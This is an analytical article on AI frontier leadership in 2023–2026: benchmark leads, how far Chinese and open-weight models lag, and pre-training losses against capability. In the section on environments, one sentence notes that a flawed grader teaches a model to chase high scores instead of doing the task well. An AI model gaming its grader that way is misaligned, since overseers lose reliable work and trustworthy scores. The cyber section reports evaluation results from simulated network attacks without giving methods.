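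Other indices would give different runs. In February 2026 OpenAI led the ECI, but The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported Anthropic in first place on that index. The two indices differed partly because Artificial Analysis had not finished testing GPT-5.3 Codex. A live leaderboard can show a lab in the lead only because the tester reached its model first. Epoch AI avoids this problem by looking back and counting from release dates.

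### Counting only the clear changes

Epoch AI counts any increase in the central score, however small, as a change of leader. It says that several leads would lengthen "moderately" if only statistically significant changes counted. The effect could be much bigger for laboratories, because removing a rival's short lead would merge the OpenAI leads before and after it into one.

A strict test would require the new leader's whole 90% interval to lie above that of the model it displaced. In the September scores, only one of the nine changes between labs up to June 2026 passes. It came on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points. So no rival clearly overtook OpenAI at any time from March 2023 to June 2026.

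This doesn't mean OpenAI was ahead throughout. The test favours whichever lab is already in front, and it is too strict because the errors in different models' scores are correlated. Epoch AI was 99% sure of GPT-6 Astra's three-point advantage over Fable 5.1, so margins of two to three points are probably real too. Both of Google's leads were in or very near this range, as were the margins of the two OpenAI releases that ended them.

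The changes of leader in early 2024 and June 2026 are weakly supported, all with margins of 1.2 points or less. If they don't count, OpenAI's first run lasts just over two years, from March 2023 to March 2025, and the run that began in December 2025 continues at least into late summer. The most reasonable reading is probably that there were a few well-supported changes of leader, separated by long periods in which either OpenAI led or no lab clearly did.

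### Autumn 2026

The margins grew in the autumn, but the leads did not last longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched it by late October. Because Epoch AI still judged Astra more likely to be ahead, the table lists OpenAI as the leader for all 67 days up to November 9.

Fable 5.2 then put Anthropic five points ahead, the largest margin by which a new lab had taken the lead since o1-mini, but GPT-6.2 Astra matched it about eight days later. Anthropic's November lead lasted longer on Artificial Analysis's index, where Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Voss, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*) and stayed in first place after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

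Google hasn't led the ECI since December 11, 2025, though Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of the top score in October. Kan and colleagues call a later model, Gemini 4 Neon, "an impressive improvement from Google" but still overrated.

### Why shorter leads need not mean closer rivals

The Decoder takes leading labs' shorter time at the top as a sign of much fiercer competition. That may be right, but their time at the top would have shrunk even if rivals had stayed just as far behind.

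One reason is the pace of progress. A model's time at the top equals the size of the next increase in the record divided by how fast the record rises, regardless of the distance between the labs. From o1-mini to Fable 5, the average increase was about 2.2 points. Epoch AI's September analysis found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that answer without a reasoning stage. An increase of 2.2 points takes about eight weeks at the faster pace and 19 weeks at the slower one.

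More frequent releases have a similar effect, because a lab that releases more often usually improves its models less each time. GPT-5's 61 days in first place ended when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scores only 0.3 points higher. No competitor had caught up with GPT-5 by then.

More frequent releases can shorten each model's time at the top while lengthening the lab's. Suppose a rival is always exactly three months behind the leading lab and releases each improvement as soon as it has one. If the leading lab releases a new model every eight months, the rival passes each one after three months and stays in front for the next five. If the leading lab releases one every two months, each model is on top for only two months before the lab's next one replaces it, but the rival never takes the lead.

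The result is different when two equally good labs take turns leading. If each releases a model every six months, halfway between the other's releases, each lead lasts three months. If each releases one every two months, each lead lasts one month. More frequent releases therefore also shorten leads in this case, even though the labs were equally good from the start.

OpenAI's run from December 2025 to June 2026 looks more like the example in which one lab is truly ahead. Four of its models led for an average of 45 days each, and no rival passed any of the first three. The autumn looks more like two equal labs taking turns. OpenAI led on September 3 and Anthropic on November 9, and the two were level by November 17.

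## How far behind are the followers, and are they catching up?

In 2026, most of the labs behind OpenAI and Anthropic trailed by one to eight months, measured from when a leader first reached the follower's score. Each lab's lag drops on the day it releases a new flagship model, then grows until the next one. The lag also depends heavily on the test. Chinese and open-weight models have come closest to the leaders on public coding tests. Across a wider range of tests, they seem to be staying about five months behind.

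### Google, xAI and Meta

Google was far behind in early 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Epoch AI dates to May 24 of that year, scored about 126 on the ECI, roughly matching GPT-4 from 14 months earlier. In 2025 Google briefly took first place twice. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model in February, but later scores reversed the order. At the end of May, Google's best model was 2.7 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, and OpenAI had overtaken Google 12 weeks earlier.

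The table shows how far behind some followers' models were on the ECI when they came out. The shorter figure in each range is the time since the release of the leading model that scored just above the follower's model, and the longer figure is the time since the release of the leading model that scored just below or level with it.

| Follower's model | Release date | Leading models on either side | Months behind |
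|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | April 5, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini | 6.7 to 9.5 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | April 9, 2025 | o1-mini, o1 | 3.7 to 6.9 |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | o3, o3-pro | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.0 to 3.9 |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October 13, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 to 1.4 |

xAI closed much of its gap in 2025. The date for Grok 3 is when outside developers could first use it through the API. xAI had announced the model on February 17, and counting from then would take seven weeks off its gap. xAI was still close in March 2026 by the Arena's measure, eight points behind Anthropic.

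Meta's path was more erratic. In July 2024 its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. Llama 4 was much further back, and Meta then went a year without a stronger flagship. The day before Muse Spark came out, Meta's gap was almost 19 months, counted from when o1-mini passed the level of Llama 4 Maverick. Muse Spark cut the gap to between two and four months. Much of the 19-month gap was time since Meta's last serious attempt, so it didn't mean that Meta needed 19 months to catch up.

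Google looks weaker on Artificial Analysis's index than on the ECI. In July 2026 scaling01 fitted a trend line to each lab's scores on the Artificial Analysis index and found Google already behind the Chinese developers.

### Chinese laboratories

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to the last date when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which had come out more than eight months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026 by about a point.

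Estimates for 2026 vary widely, and much of the disagreement comes from who chose the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model looked only about two months behind.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it scores individual questions and gives equal weight to five fields. On three public mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97%, close to GPT-5.5's 96% to 100%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is an American agency and therefore not neutral, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it had the results, which makes a biased selection less likely.

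The same thing happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on June 16. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would mean a lag of about three to nine weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

A month later, some observers concluded from Moonshot's Kimi K3 that the gap had nearly closed. *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said the model could narrow the American lead to "weeks". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag.

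There was evidence for this view. K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released seven days earlier. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and that none tested hacking, very long documents or serious mathematics. K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some American models scored close to 90%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. K3 was four to five months behind on the ECI, which includes FrontierMath.

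Moonshot released its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. 佘 (2026), in the ifeng column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes the preceding two months as gloomy. In that time, Chinese developers released only small, cheap models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched flagships. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon.

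Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the model was then 64 days behind the leaders.

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Months behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | 6 |
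| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |

Two of the measures cover more than one model, and both show a smaller gap for the later model. On CAISI's tests, the gap was two months smaller for GLM-5.2 than for DeepSeek V4 Pro, though some of the tests changed between the two evaluations. On the Progress Index, Moonshot's gap was a month smaller in November than in July. The other differences in the table mostly reflect which tests were used. If a model lags by two months or less on public tests but by six to eight months when some of the tests are private, the longer figure is probably the better guide to what it can do on an unfamiliar problem.

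### Open-weight models, and why 64 days became 93

Raschka measures the backward-looking gap on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. Counting from that date, Raschka's figure for K3.1 Pro was 64 days on November 4 and 93 days on December 3, although the model had not changed.

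The number would have grown by the same 29 days even if the American labs had released nothing in November, although Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which scored 368, did widen the gap in points to 31. Such a count therefore depends on both the real gap in capability and the age of the follower's latest model.

Kimi K3 shows how large the effect can be. It was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. About 100 days later, just before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, the company's best open-weight model was about 195 days behind. K3.1 Pro cut the lag to 64 days. Between the two releases, Moonshot's lag averaged nearly five months, much longer than on either release day.

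American open-weight models are further behind. The best of them, Amazon's Ergo, matched the score of Fable 5, which was released in June, 175 days before Ergo's weights came out on December 1. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of Ergo.

Epoch AI has twice estimated the gap for open-weight models as a group. In October 2025, it put the average gap at about three months and seven ECI points, with a central estimate of 3.5 months and a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For January to May 2026, it found an average of four months and eight points. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

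The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, because four is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch AI changed its method in between. Under the newer method, an open model has caught up with a leading model if the leading model is not significantly better, meaning that the open one comes out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the index. If the open model's central score has to be higher, the average gap is six months. Dividing the eight-point gap by the usual gain of 15 points a year also gives a little over six months, so four months is a low estimate of how far behind the open models are.

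Chinese models trail by seven months and open-weight models by three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Part of the difference is due to Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B kept the open-weight group level with the leaders for part of 2024. The Chinese figure is also averaged over days, so the long wait for a match to GPT-4 counts for a lot. The October 2025 figure for open-weight models is averaged over score levels, and the same wait covers only a small part of that scale. The open-weight figure also treats any difference that isn't statistically significant as a match.

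### A small rating gap and a gap of months

Stanford HAI announced in 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". Its main evidence was the Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 1,503 points to 1,464 in March. Stanford HAI expresses this 39-point difference as 2.7%.

The 2.7% figure means very little because only differences between Arena ratings matter. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would not change any predicted win rate, but it would shrink the 2.7% to 1.6%. Even in May 2023, when the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points and would have won 73% of votes between them, the gap was only 15% by this method.

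The 39-point gap is easier to interpret as the time the leaders took to gain that many points. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, 39 points equal about five months. The average pace since spring 2023, when the top rating was 1,322, is slower, and at that pace 39 points equal about seven months. These rough conversions are close to Epoch AI's estimates for Chinese models. The Arena and the ECI therefore give fairly similar estimates of the gap, and the dispute is mostly about how to describe it.

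The two descriptions are useful for different purposes. With a 39-point deficit, the Chinese model still gets about 44% of the votes, so an ordinary user would often not notice which model was better. Both can handle most questions that people ask. The gap may well have closed for a company choosing a chatbot, but five months is the more useful figure for a government that wants to know how soon a dangerous new ability will spread.

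DeepSeek-R1 is an even clearer case. In February 2025 it was within five Arena points of the best American model, a gap so small that voters would prefer each model about half the time. By Raschka's count, it was 130 days behind when it was released in January.

Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models fell to seven points in August 2024 but was back up to 49 in March 2026. By the same conversion, 49 points correspond to six and a half to nine months.

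### Is the gap shrinking?

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows that the trend in the open-weight lag depends on which measures are used. In June, Dborin measured the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. A straight line through the points reached zero on about December 3, 2026. But when Dborin repeated the analysis for 18 of Artificial Analysis's measures, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

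Coding explains most of the difference. Open models went from 15 months behind to one or two months behind on the coding index, but fell moderately further behind on most other tests. An index that weights coding heavily will therefore show open models catching up.

The gap did not reach zero by December 3. On that date the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. On the index whose trend Dborin had extended, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Six weeks earlier, at the model's October launch, Artificial Analysis judged that it would cut the open–closed gap from 12 points to three once its weights were out, 佘 reports. Newer closed models then restored almost all of the gap.

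The flat average also has weaknesses. Its 18 measures overlap, because four are composite indices that include some of the other tests. Several are so old that every strong model scores near the maximum, so the lag in months depends on tiny differences in score. The ECI avoids some of these problems, and it does not show convergence either. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic was gaining at least 18 points a year on it in mid-2026, compared with about 16 for Z.ai and 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. If those trends continue, Chinese models will never catch the American leaders, although the same analysis projects that they will overtake them in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index.

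In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single trend describes the gap between leaders and followers. They argue that each benchmark is useful for only a limited time, because its designers build it to separate the models of the day and it saturates as developers work to raise their scores. A chart that follows one set of tests for years will therefore show followers catching up near the end, when the leaders have no room left to improve.

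Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading lab makes an advance and pulls ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. The researchers gave each era's models a set of tests from that era and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model. That time halved from each era to the next.

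This is a plausible account of why the gap keeps opening and closing, but the halving is based on only three eras. It also depends on which model counts as the first of its era and on tests that the firm chose partly by taste. More importantly, matching the first model of an era is different from matching the current leader. If followers now needed six months to copy an advance instead of 12, but leaders made advances twice as often, the followers would still be just as many advances behind. Followers can therefore copy faster while their lag stays at about five months.

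### Coding and hacking

Public tests support the claim that followers are closest in coding. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the part of a program that users see. The Decoder reports a rating of 1,679 for Kimi K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5, a gap large enough for Kimi K3 to win about 57% of votes between the two. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models use a computer's command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 66.4.

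The apparent convergence in coding holds up less well on tests that developers can't practise on. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on the public SWE-bench Verified, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but only 42% against 78% on the private PortBench. Both test software engineering, but the gap is six times as large on PortBench. Some of the convergence may therefore come from practice on familiar kinds of problem. These comparisons include no published PortBench results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may have done better.

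Hacking draws on many of the same skills, and it is where the lag matters most directly for safety. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before anyone can download an equivalent without safeguards. It found that the gap shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but in longer simulated attacks on computer networks it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

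Those comparisons were with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows that Moonshot, an open-weight developer, had not fully matched that jump by July. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. On a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target program in about 20 cases, and K3 in none. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights within days.

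## Do leads from new methods last longer than leads from greater scale?

In April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 149.7 on the ECI, almost the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A developer that gains a lead by spending more may therefore not keep it for long.

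A scale lead comes from applying more computing power, more data or a larger model to known methods. A new-method lead comes from a new way of training or running models, such as having them reason before they answer. Ideas spread quickly and data centres take years to build, so new-method leads should be shorter. The record partly supports this. Rivals needed 352 days to match GPT-4, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up, and 130 days to match its first reasoning models. But OpenAI then stayed in first place for 194 days by improving those models while others copied them, and the largest known training runs of 2025 produced no lead.

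### How a lead wears off

Researchers publish papers and take what they know to new employers. Engineers at other labs can also learn from how a product behaves. When a chatbot pauses for a minute and then solves a problem it used to get wrong, they learn that longer reasoning helps, and they can drop the other ideas they were testing. A lab that is behind can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, when it released R1 alongside versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that it had trained on R1's outputs.

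It is hard to know how much each of these routes contributes, because developers rarely say where they got an idea, and one that has trained on a rival's answers has good reason not to disclose it.

Some know-how is hard to copy. The general method for reinforcement learning is public, but a developer also needs environments, which are practice tasks with automatic graders. Anthropic runs thousands of them, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic published in December. A rival that has read every paper still has to build its own environments and find the mistakes in them, because a badly designed grader teaches the model to seek high scores instead of doing the task well.

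Scale is harder to copy than new methods because it takes chips, electricity and money. But as methods improve, a given level of capability takes less computing power, so a follower can reach the leader's old score on a much smaller budget. The leader can still use the better methods on its bigger computer, provided it learns of them in time.

Scale also helps labs find new methods. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A lab with more chips can try more ideas, so a lead from a new method may have begun as a lead in scale.

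### What the published losses show

Until November 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess whether a lead came from new methods or greater scale. Then *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed OpenAI's pre-training losses back to GPT-3.5, although this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed Anthropic's losses in response.

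As Kaplan notes, pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but very different capability, the developer must have gained the difference after pre-training. The table compares four OpenAI models. The losses and the scores on Anthropic's index come from Kaplan's article, as reported by both 机器之心 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report. Anthropic's index follows Epoch AI's method but adds internal benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores from July 2026.

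| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's index | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, meaning they predicted text equally well, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index, which is about a year of progress at the frontier. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three models but scored below both reasoning models. Epoch AI's scores rank the four models in the same order, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Similarly, three successive Anthropic Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

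Differences in loss are easier to picture as differences in perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 gives a perplexity of 2.47, meaning that the model was on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing evenly among 2.47 options. GPT-4.5 brought this down to 2.40, a small drop but a large one by the standards of the time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o amounted to 15 months of progress.

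METR, which published this analysis, found no comparable acceleration in capability, as measured by the ECI, when the loss began falling seven times faster, 机器之心 reports. A given drop in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in ECI points.

Loss separates the effects of pre-training from those of later training, which only roughly matches the distinction between scale and method. A developer can lower the loss with cleaner data or a better algorithm as well as with a larger model. It can also scale up reinforcement learning, which is part of later training, and o3's gain over o1 may come as much from extra computing power as from new ideas.

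### Why losses from two labs can't be compared

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's loss of 0.279 is less than a third of GPT-4o's, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic was ahead. OpenAI measures loss on held-out files from its own codebase, while Anthropic uses its own code, and any model predicts repetitive, tidy code more easily than messy code.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the labs also split text into pieces differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same file, and each has a total loss of 900. The average loss is 0.9 for the model that divides the file into 1,000 pieces and 0.6 for the one that divides it into 1,500 shorter pieces.

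*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's advice to compare only the shapes of the two curves, which are very similar. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, from 0.904 to 0.761. Over almost the same period, Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, from 0.279 to 0.237. The length of the pieces each lab splits text into doesn't affect these percentages, as long as the lab splits text the same way for all its models. The choice of text does affect them, so the match may be partly luck.

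Even one lab's figures can be misleading. OpenAI changed how it splits text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published numbers aren't corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out text is small. Comparing the four models in the table with each other is safer than comparing them with GPT-4, because all four came after the change.

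### GPT-4

GPT-4 is the closest recorded example of a lead from scale alone. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Anthropic's Claude 2 came out four months later and scored 6.5 points lower. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for Claude 2 is 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth as many.

Parekh reads OpenAI's chart as showing that GPT-4 also cut the pre-training loss to about 0.91, from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. No model OpenAI released before 2026 improved on GPT-4's loss by as much. Some of GPT-4's gain surely came from better methods, but OpenAI published too little about how it built the model for anyone to say how much.

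Claude 3 Opus narrowly ended GPT-4's lead in February 2024, and three other labs caught up or nearly did between May and July. In May, Google passed GPT-4's score with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and DeepSeek came within 0.3 points of it with DeepSeek-V2. Meta passed it in July with the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B.

Some followers passed GPT-4 by using at least as much computing power. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, took the same amount as GPT-4, and that xAI's Grok-2 took more, at 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Late-2024 versions of these two models scored three to five points above GPT-4. Other followers used much less computing power. In December 2024 DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 by seven points with less than a sixth as much, and in March 2025 Google's small open-weight model Gemma 3 27B beat it by five points with about a ninth. So in two years the computing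 power needed to match GPT-4's score fell at least ninefold, or threefold a year. OpenAI's advantage from scale would have shrunk at roughly that rate even if no rival had bought a larger computer.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on September 12, 2024, and the full o1 in December. The reinforcement learning was new, but the underlying pre-trained model was apparently no better than GPT-4o's, which had the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes from the same chart that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after pre-training.

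OpenAI hid o1-preview's full reasoning from users, so rivals could not simply train on it, but they could see that the approach worked. Google announced Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking 98 days after o1-preview's release. DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, after 130 days, which is the lag that Raschka counts. In February, xAI announced Grok-3 mini and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four other labs therefore had reasoning models at about the level of o1-preview or above it within 165 days, whereas no lab had matched GPT-4 after twice that time.

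DeepSeek built R1 by adding reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3, which it had released less than four weeks before R1. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 3.5 × 10²⁴ for R1, so the reinforcement learning added only about 6% more computation. It raised the model's ECI score by 6.7 points.

Meta's Llama 3.1 models give a rough idea of how much larger a model would have to be to make such a gain by scale alone. Meta released three sizes on the same day, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI scores them at 115.5, 125.1 and 127.7. That is about seven points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed a model more than eight times as large to gain what it got from reasoning. It might have needed an even larger one, because going from 70 to 405 billion parameters added less than three points.

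DeepSeek then published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. Alibaba's Qwen3 came within 0.1 points of R1's score 99 days later. That isn't much faster than the 130 days DeepSeek had needed to match a method that OpenAI kept mostly secret. Two intervals are weak evidence, but they suggest that much of the delay is the time it takes to train and debug a model, and that secrecy adds only a little.

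Despite this, OpenAI did not immediately lose first place. R1 scored three points more than o1-mini, but by January OpenAI was selling the full o1, which scored three points more than R1. No rival passed o1 until late March, and DeepSeek's May update of R1 still scored slightly below it. A lead from a new method can therefore continue after rivals copy the method, as long as the inventor is still finding easy improvements when the copies arrive.

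### The Claude Mythos class

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is harder to classify. It has the same pre-training loss, 0.250, as Claude Fable 5, the public model of the same class, which suggests that the two share a pre-trained base. That base was clearly much better than those of a year earlier (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a loss of 0.279), but Anthropic has not said whether it was also much larger.

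Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gives a partial answer, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and credits algorithms for many of the recent gains. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) says that total includes reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov, commenting on that post, points out that "most" means Mythos and Fable could have used more. Nesov's working guess for Fable 5 is 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If that is right, the Mythos class owed a good deal to scale.

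Within the month, on April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 161, level with Fable 5 and with scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. OpenAI seems to have reached this score in a different way. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5's pre-training loss is similar to that of GPT-4.5, which was 14 months old by then. Yet the standard GPT-5.5 scored 21 points more than GPT-4.5. Almost all of that gain must have come from training after pre-training, and the Pro version also used more computing power for each answer.

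OpenAI could not have copied anything in a few weeks, so GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished when Mythos Preview appeared. But only the Pro version matched Mythos Preview. OpenAI's standard models did not pass the class until GPT-6 Astra in September, and by then OpenAI had also improved its pre-training, reaching a loss of about 0.78.

Labs that release open weights took longer to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's level of 323 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index by November 4, when Moonshot published the model's weights. That was 148 days after Fable 5 came out and about seven months after Mythos Preview.

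The later Fable models show that gains within a single line of models can come from different sources. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss barely moved, from 0.250 to 0.248, but the score on Anthropic's own index rose from 169.9 to 174.6, so nearly all of that gain came from training after pre-training. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by a similar amount, to 179.4, but the loss fell much further, to 0.237, so better pre-training probably contributed.

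### Does a larger training run buy a lead?

If scale were enough, the developers with the largest training runs should have led the index. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates for some of the main models of 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 141.8 |
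| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 380 | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 350 | 139.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 | 149.7 |

The three largest training runs produced Grok 4, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, none of which ever took first place. GPT-4.5 used 18 times as much computing power as GPT-4 but was already five points behind o1 when it came out. Less than four weeks later, an updated DeepSeek V3 came within about half a point of GPT-4.5 with less than a hundredth of the computing power. Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computing power as GPT-5 but scored 2.9 points lower.

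Epoch AI labels the computing power figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. If each were wrong by a factor of three, in opposite directions, the difference between them could disappear. The confidence intervals for the two models' scores also overlap, so it isn't certain that GPT-5 was better.

R1 and Grok 3 are a more reliable comparison. Epoch AI is confident of its figure for R1 and considers the one for Grok 3 likely, and errors consistent with those ratings are too small to explain a hundredfold difference. The two models scored within a point of each other. R1 reasons before it answers and the version of Grok 3 in the table does not, so this is about as direct a comparison of method and scale as the data allow. R1's score may slightly overstate its ability, because Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models like R1 focus their training more on benchmarks.

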